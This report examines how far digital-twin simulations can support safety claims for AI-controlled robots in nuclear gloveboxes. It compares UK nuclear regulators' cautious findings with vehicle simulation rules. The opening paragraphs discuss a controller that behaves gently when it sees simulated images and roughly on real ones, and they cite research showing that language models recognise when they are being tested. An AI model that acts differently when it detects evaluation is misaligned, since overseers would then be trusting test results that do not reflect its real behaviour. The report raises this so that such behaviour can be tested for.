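A twin score would also mislead if a controller behaved differently because an image looked simulated. This could happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose developers train a controller partly in simulation, with a penalty for high forces, and partly on recordings of people who pushed rather hard. The network could learn to move gently when the image looks simulated and roughly when it looks real. Tests in the twin would then measure only the gentle behaviour.

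Li, Jain and their colleagues measured how well simulation predicts success but did not test for this pattern. Their comparisons do show that appearance matters, since Octo-Base's success rate depended on the colours of the simulated arm. A direct test would keep the physics and scene fixed, change only cues such as shadows and image noise, and measure whether the controller's speeds and forces change.

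Some developers now use language models to direct robots. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. The study did not involve robots or measure whether the models acted differently when they recognised a test. It gives developers a reason to test whether a robot's controller does so, but not to assume that it will.

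### Changes that end a validation

A validation result describes the robot, the workplace, the controller and the tasks as they were during validation. The Fukushima arm entered the reactor about 20 months after its combined tests, with replaced parts and different cameras. TEPCO therefore repeated the movement checks after maintenance and used the mock-up to check how well operators could see with the new cameras.

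Different changes undermine different parts of the evidence. For a glovebox, the developer might agree on the following triggers before the robot starts work.

| Change | What may no longer be accurate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A worn or replaced motor | Delays, friction and maximum force | Tests of that joint, then the scenarios that depend on force |
| New lighting or a new camera | The simulated images | Image comparisons, then closed-loop trials |
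| A moved shelf | The geometry | A scan, then the scenarios near the shelf |
| A retrained controller | Its failure rates and the closed-loop agreement | All safety scenarios, with new paired trials |
| A new task | The choice of scenarios and safety quantities | The hazard analysis, then validation for the new work |

Engineers can still use a measurement of the gripper's friction as evidence after they retrain the controller. The old controller's record of runs without failure does not carry over, because even a better controller can fail where the old one succeeded, as happened with the walking robot studied by He and colleagues.

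Something in a working glovebox changes every day, so no validation would last if every change triggered a new one. Basing the triggers on the safety margin avoids this problem. Suppose the smallest clearance that the twin predicts is 10 millimetres, and its error can reach 4 millimetres. A shelf could then move up to 6 millimetres towards the arm before a collision became possible. A trigger at 3 millimetres would ignore most daily variation and still leave some room for error in the scan.

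DORADO is meant to automate part of this. Its software would compare new laser scans with earlier ones, highlight differences larger than a set tolerance, update the twin and raise an alarm if necessary. Räty and colleagues acknowledge that such change detection is at an early stage in demolition work, and expect the project's main results in 2027. The tolerance will matter as much as the software, because if it is 20 millimetres, the shelf can cause a collision without triggering an alarm.

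The developer should also compare each new scan with the approved layout, not just with the previous scan. Three successive shifts of 2.5 millimetres would each stay below the 3-millimetre trigger, but together would move the shelf 7.5 millimetres and use up the whole margin. Since a scan cannot detect weaker grip or a brittle window, the developer also needs triggers based on behaviour, such as a near miss or a motor torque outside its predicted range. A fixed expiry date helps with changes that produce no warning.

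### A precise number from an unvalidated twin

A twin produces precise numbers whether or not anyone has validated it. Suppose a developer simulates 3 million tasks and sees no breach of the glovebox. The usual formula gives a breach rate below 1 in a million tasks, with 95% confidence. The operator plans 10,000 tasks a year, estimates that a breach would cost £10 million, and is considering a mechanical guard that would cost £300,000 a year. At 1 breach per million tasks, breaches would cost an expected £100,000 a year, so the guard appears to cost more than it would save.

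The guard would be worth its price if the real failure rate were above 3 in a million. But nobody has validated the twin's contact forces, and the only real evidence is 60 trials on a mock-up without a failure, which are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. Those trials are too few to show whether the rate is above or below 3 in a million, so the operator has rejected the guard based only on the twin. If the developer had reported that the rate was unknown, the operator would probably have bought the guard.

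The number can cause further harm after the decision. Managers may cancel the real trials that would have exposed the error, and a supervisor who believes breaches almost never happen may watch the arm less closely.

A rough twin may still give decision makers a better basis for choosing than a guess. The developer can make it more useful by showing how much its results depend on properties nobody has measured. Suppose the twin records no breaches if the window can withstand 100 newtons, but 400 breaches in the same 3 million runs if the window cracks at 70. With the weaker window, the expected cost of breaches would be about £13 million a year. The operator would have good reason to buy the guard, or at least to find out what force cracks the window before deciding not to.

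## How much weight regulators give to evidence from twins

When a developer includes twin results in a safety case, the regulator has to decide whether a safety claim may depend on those results or only be supported by them. A claim depends on evidence if it would be unjustified without it. For example, a developer may claim that a robot arm will not breach its containment. If the main reason is that no run in the twin produced a dangerous force, the claim depends on the twin. If engineers have pushed the arm against a test wall at full power and the wall held, the claim depends on that test, and twin runs in which the arm rarely touches the wall are only supporting evidence.

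UK nuclear regulators and their advisers have mostly discussed twins as supporting evidence. Vehicle regulators accept simulation as part of the safety evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible.

### The 2023 sandbox

At the first workshop on the robotic glovebox, participants sorted their ideas into four columns. They listed data from real-world glovebox tests and a comparison of the arm's maximum force with what the glovebox can withstand under "key evidence". They put the role of twins "in providing confidence in synthetic environment" under "other comments". This suggests that they gave twins less weight than physical tests, and although a brainstorming chart is weak evidence, later discussions also suggested this.

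The participants did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI component's reliability, and they feared that reliability figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade of reliability for safety functions, had also failed. ONR and the Environment Agency therefore advise analysts to set the probability of an AI failure to 1 where the failure could have significant consequences, until somebody finds a way to assess the uncertainty.

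An invented example shows what this rule costs and what it buys. Suppose that a breach is tolerable once in 10,000 years, and that the AI has one chance a year to drive the arm into the wall. Then

yearly chance of a breach = P(AI fails) × P(wall breaks when it does)

With the first factor set to 1, the wall may break in only 1 of 10,000 such collisions. If regulators instead accepted a figure of 1 in 100 for the AI, based on twin tests, a wall that broke in 1 of 100 collisions would be enough. But if the twin had left something out and the AI's true figure were 1 in 5, the weaker wall would be breached every 500 years on average, 20 times too often. An error in the twin's estimate of the AI's reliability cannot have this effect under the cautious rule, because the rule does not use that estimate.

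Because of the rule, participants wanted a containment that withstands any force a faulty arm might apply. They also discussed weaker arms, designs in which the arm cannot hit the containment, and a system without AI that confirms each movement separately.

Twins are still useful under this rule, because engineers have to find the posture in which a faulty arm pushes hardest on the weakest panel, and a twin lets them search thousands of postures. The answer does not depend on the controller, and engineers can check it by pressing the real arm against a force gauge. The rule is harder to apply to accidents that a wall cannot stop. If analysts assume that the AI will gather fissile samples in one place, something other than the AI has to limit how much material the box holds.

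Participants expected rigorous trials to be essential but doubted that tests alone could establish a reliability claim. Because small changes in lighting or temperature can alter an AI system's performance, they thought some tests that engineers normally run at the factory might have to take place on site. They also advised developers who move an AI model to a new phase of operation to assume that its old training data are inadequate unless they can show otherwise. For a controller trained in a twin, that would put the burden of proof on the developer when the robot enters the real box. In the findings, twin comparators again have a supporting role, as one possible source of independent challenge.

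The sandbox's other application used AI to look for defects in plant structures. Its original brief mentioned digital twins as a way to show how long a component could stay in service, but the organisers found this so challenging that they moved it to a separate workshop. Participants there agreed to grade the use of machine learning by the safety significance of the structure. For structures of low significance, it could inform automated processes. For more significant ones, it could help to optimise safety margins if engineers treated the uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant, ONR thought it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument, though it might show how conservative the existing margins are. A regulator could sensibly apply the same grading to digital twins.

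ONR and the Environment Agency stress that these are findings from two applications, not formal regulatory positions. A developer can use them to anticipate an inspector's questions, but following them does not guarantee approval.

### Three regulators and a second sandbox

In September 2024, ONR published a paper of principles with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes this as the first time international regulators had worked together on such principles. The paper covers existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management of the AI throughout its life, and documentation of its safety and security. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The autonomous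 glovebox scores high on both, and the supervisory mode scores lower on autonomy. CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance, so it does not oblige any of the three regulators to accept or reject a simulated test.

The second UK sandbox finished in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of computer vision, finding defects in X-ray images of welds and characterising nuclear waste. Both use models that learn one task from labelled examples and do not change afterwards. These are much easier problems than a robot arm choosing its own movements, partly because a person can check the answer against the same X-ray.

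For the welds, the developers did set a numerical target. The AI should detect at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. Demonstrating this takes 29 defective welds in a row without a miss, while demonstrating that the glovebox robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The weld target does not contradict the 2023 finding, because a developer can test it on real welds and the system has other layers of protection.

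One of the waste projects shows how much those other layers matter. The AI picks out particular items for separate disposal. Its detection performance is about 80%, while the existing manual process makes no misplacement errors. A gamma detector that uses no AI then checks the items the AI picks out. This catches harmless items picked out by mistake, but if the detector checks nothing else, it cannot catch a radioactive item the AI missed.

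The 2026 findings mention synthetic data only briefly. Because good manufacturing leaves few defective welds to learn from, ONR suggests that developers consider at the outset whether synthetic data or data from other applications would be appropriate. Simulated training data may therefore be acceptable, but the findings don't establish how much a simulated test should count. In another waste project, which uses video of falling drops to estimate how runny a sludge is, the developers will probably get their training data from a physical rig that drops materials with known properties.

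Two other findings affect how long evidence from a twin stays valid. A developer who moves an AI system to a new use has to validate it again. General lessons from the first use may speed this up, but they help less if the new use relies more on the AI's decisions. Not every change to a working system requires complete revalidation, so the developer should agree on a way to judge which changes do.

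ONR also suggests that an operator could start with strict controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain, collect evidence from early operation, and then relax the controls that prove unnecessary, provided that the system fails safely throughout. If the robot has a twin, the operator could also use those early records to check how well the twin predicts what the real arm does.

The tone is more encouraging than in 2023. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation, and it now sees signs that suitable system design may allow an adequate demonstration of safety in some applications. These findings, too, are not a formal position, and a separate regulatory team would assess any real application.

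### Adelard's research for ONR

ONR also commissioned Adelard to study how nuclear regulation could safely allow AI, and published the results as research report ONR-RRR-133. The report's longer part, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), covers simulation in more detail than either sandbox did. Adelard's conclusions are advice to ONR.

Its glossary defines a digital twin as a computer model used in machine-learning simulations, such as a model of the place where the AI will work. The definition does not require anyone to update the model with data from that place. An inspector using this definition would call a simulated glovebox a twin even if nobody had compared it with the real one for years, so a developer should state how and when engineers last matched the two.

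Adelard is doubtful about controllers trained only in simulation, because even the most detailed model simplifies reality and nobody can predict well how small differences in the training data will change the resulting AI. Adelard would therefore use simulated data mainly to make up for weaknesses in other data. It also counts the simulated environment in reinforcement learning as training data, and expects developers to show that training data are relevant, trustworthy and sufficient.

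Its larger objection applies to all testing of AI, including tests on real machines, so making the twin perfect would not resolve it. Engineers test ordinary software at the values where its behaviour should change, and can reasonably predict what happens between them. An AI component may fail far from any such value, so success in two similar tests does not guarantee success in between.

The objection is weaker against random testing, because a run of tests without failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate even if the controller behaves erratically between the tested scenarios. The scenarios do have to match the real work, and Adelard rightly warns that they can match it less well as sensors degrade or operations change.

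One of Adelard's proposals is to check the AI's plans on a digital twin before the robot carries them out. This would give the twin much more weight. Adelard thinks such a system might be justifiable even if the AI often fails, provided conventional methods can recognise a good plan.

The safety claim would then depend entirely on the twin. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous plan in 1 of 10 tasks and the twin wrongly passes 1% of those plans. A dangerous plan gets through in 1 of 1,000 tasks. If the regulator assumes that every plan is dangerous, as the 2023 rule implies, the figure is 1 in 100. The inspector could worry less about how the AI works but would have to examine the twin's false-safe results closely, using plans this AI actually produces. A developer may be able to supply that evidence for a plan that moves the arm through open space, but it will be much harder to supply for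 one that presses on an old window.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades a system's risk by its autonomy, by the effect of a failure on safety functions, and by whether conventional monitors or people can detect the failure. It rates an AI failure with a significant effect on safety functions as medium risk if the failure is detectable and high risk if it is not. A twin comparator could therefore lower a robot's risk rating if it reliably exposed failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Adelard recommends working out how to assure systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones, so the autonomous glovebox would come later. It judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of the route map.

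### Credibility tests for vehicle simulations

Road vehicle regulators have gone further. EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It lets a manufacturer use virtual tests as part of its evidence if the simulation tools pass a credibility assessment. The assessors consider what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The table groups the main evidence the manufacturer must provide and gives a glovebox equivalent for each part.

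| Part of the assessment | What the manufacturer documents | Glovebox equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Software versions, the team's experience and the origin of the data | A record of which twin produced each result, and from which scans |
| Description | The purpose, assumptions and limits of the tools | A statement that the twin covers rigid objects but not loose cable |
| Verification | Checks of the code and calculations, and of how sensitive the results are to the inputs | A rerun with shorter time steps and different friction |
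| Validation | Comparisons with physical tests, using stated measures of agreement | Paired trials on a mock-up |
| Uncertainty | How uncertain inputs and models affect the results | A range for the peak force on the wall |

Most of this resembles the general engineering standards for simulation, but the legal effect differs. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 10,000 versions of a pedestrian stepping into the road and stages 20 of them on a track. If the assessors accept the tools, the evidence for the other 9,980 is simulated. Simulation is only part of the basis for approval, because the authority also examines the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management, requires track and road tests, and receives reports once the vehicles are in service. The regulation sets no single accuracy threshold for all simulations, so much depends on the assessors' judgement.

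The United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries outside the EU also apply, have moved in the same direction. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer must show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results agree with physical tests. UN Regulation 171, on systems that assist a driver with steering and speed, took effect in 2024 and includes a fuller credibility assessment.

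In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations usually enter into force about six months after such a vote, so this one would probably not apply before early 2027.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers industrial machines. If software with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in certifying it. The risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve after sale, and the control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The regulation does not apply in Great Britain, but its limit on movement resembles the UK sandbox's preference for a boundary that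 holds whatever the AI does.

### Why cars and gloveboxes get different treatment

The difference probably depends mostly on whether physical barriers are available. Engineers can put a robot arm in a box it cannot break, and in most situations the arm can stop safely. They cannot enclose a car on a public road, and stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. A regulator who assumed that the driving software always fails would have to ban automated driving. Vehicle regulators therefore need evidence about how often the software fails, and simulation is the most practical way to cover rare events. Nuclear regulators can often do without that evidence by requiring a stronger box.

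Cars also produce far more data. If 1,000 identical cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, the manufacturer can compare its simulation with 50,000 kilometres of real driving daily. One glovebox robot needs 600 working days to complete 30,000 tasks, which a hundred identical robots in identical boxes could complete in 6. But legacy gloveboxes differ in shape, contents and condition, so records from one are weaker evidence about the next. A car manufacturer can also spread the cost of validation over every car of a type, while the twin of an old glovebox may serve a single robot for a few years.

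The consequences of failure also differ in more than severity. A car crash usually harms a few people, and governments have long measured such harm as a rate per kilometre. A leak from a glovebox may injure nobody and still contaminate a building and leave a large amount of waste. But a software error in one car is present in the whole fleet, while an error in one glovebox robot may affect only one room.

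The form of regulation depends partly on what is being approved. A vehicle authority approves a type of vehicle for general use, so it needs the same procedure for every manufacturer. UK nuclear operators argue that a particular system is safe at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers its goal-setting approach better suited to new technology than detailed rules, which take time to mature.

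### Should nuclear regulators adopt the vehicle model?

Old gloveboxes provide the best argument for moving towards the vehicle model. ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledge that some of the protections they discuss may only be available in new designs. If an operator cannot strengthen an old box and is not allowed to use twin results to support any of the safety claim, it must either use a much weaker robot arm or have technicians keep working through the gloves.

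UK law requires operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which involves comparing the alternatives. Adelard accepts that an operator might justify an AI system whose failures could cause harm if it prevents more serious risks. But nobody can make that comparison while assuming that the AI always fails. Suppose that technicians puncture a glove in 1 in 2,000 tasks, and that a robot would cause an equally serious accident in 1 in 20,000. The robot is ten times safer, but with its failure probability set to 1, it appears 2,000 times more dangerous than the technicians. Assuming failure is prudent when designing a containment, but it is a poor way to decide whether people should continue to do the work. That decision requires an estimate of the robot's failure rate, and tests in a twin, corrected with real trials, are one of the few ways to get one.

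A published credibility assessment would also make approval more predictable. In the near term, ONR expects the framework of evidence to be defined separately for each application of AI. Developers therefore have to guess how much validation an inspector will want, and inspectors have to judge each unfamiliar twin from scratch.

One argument against giving weight to evidence from twins is that they are hard to validate (validation row of the table). Vehicle rules give weight to simulations that agree with physical tests, but glovebox developers have few physical tests from conditions close to the hazard. A strict credibility assessment would therefore exclude many glovebox twins from the claims for which developers most want to use them, while a loose one would give official standing to simulated contact forces that nobody has checked. Managers might also mistake approval of the simulation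 tools for approval of the robot. If operators could use simulated evidence to justify weaker containment, those under pressure to save money would have a reason to build it.

Nuclear regulators could adopt the assessment without giving it the same weight as vehicle rules do. Asking every developer for the documents in the table would add little work compared with the rest of a safety case, and a developer who cannot describe the limits of a twin should not be relying on it anyway. The weight could depend on the claim. A validated twin could reasonably be sufficient evidence for the modest claim about how often the arm will trip its speed guard. With enough paired trials on a mock-up, it could also provide part of the evidence for a comparison between the robot and manual work.

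A few hundred real trials cannot confirm a claim that the arm will almost never breach its containment, and the first sign that the claim is wrong may be a breach. Regulators are right to be cautious about such claims, as they are now. An operator who cannot strengthen the walls of an old glovebox would do better to fit the arm with motors too weak to break them, and use the twin to find out which jobs the weaker arm can still do.
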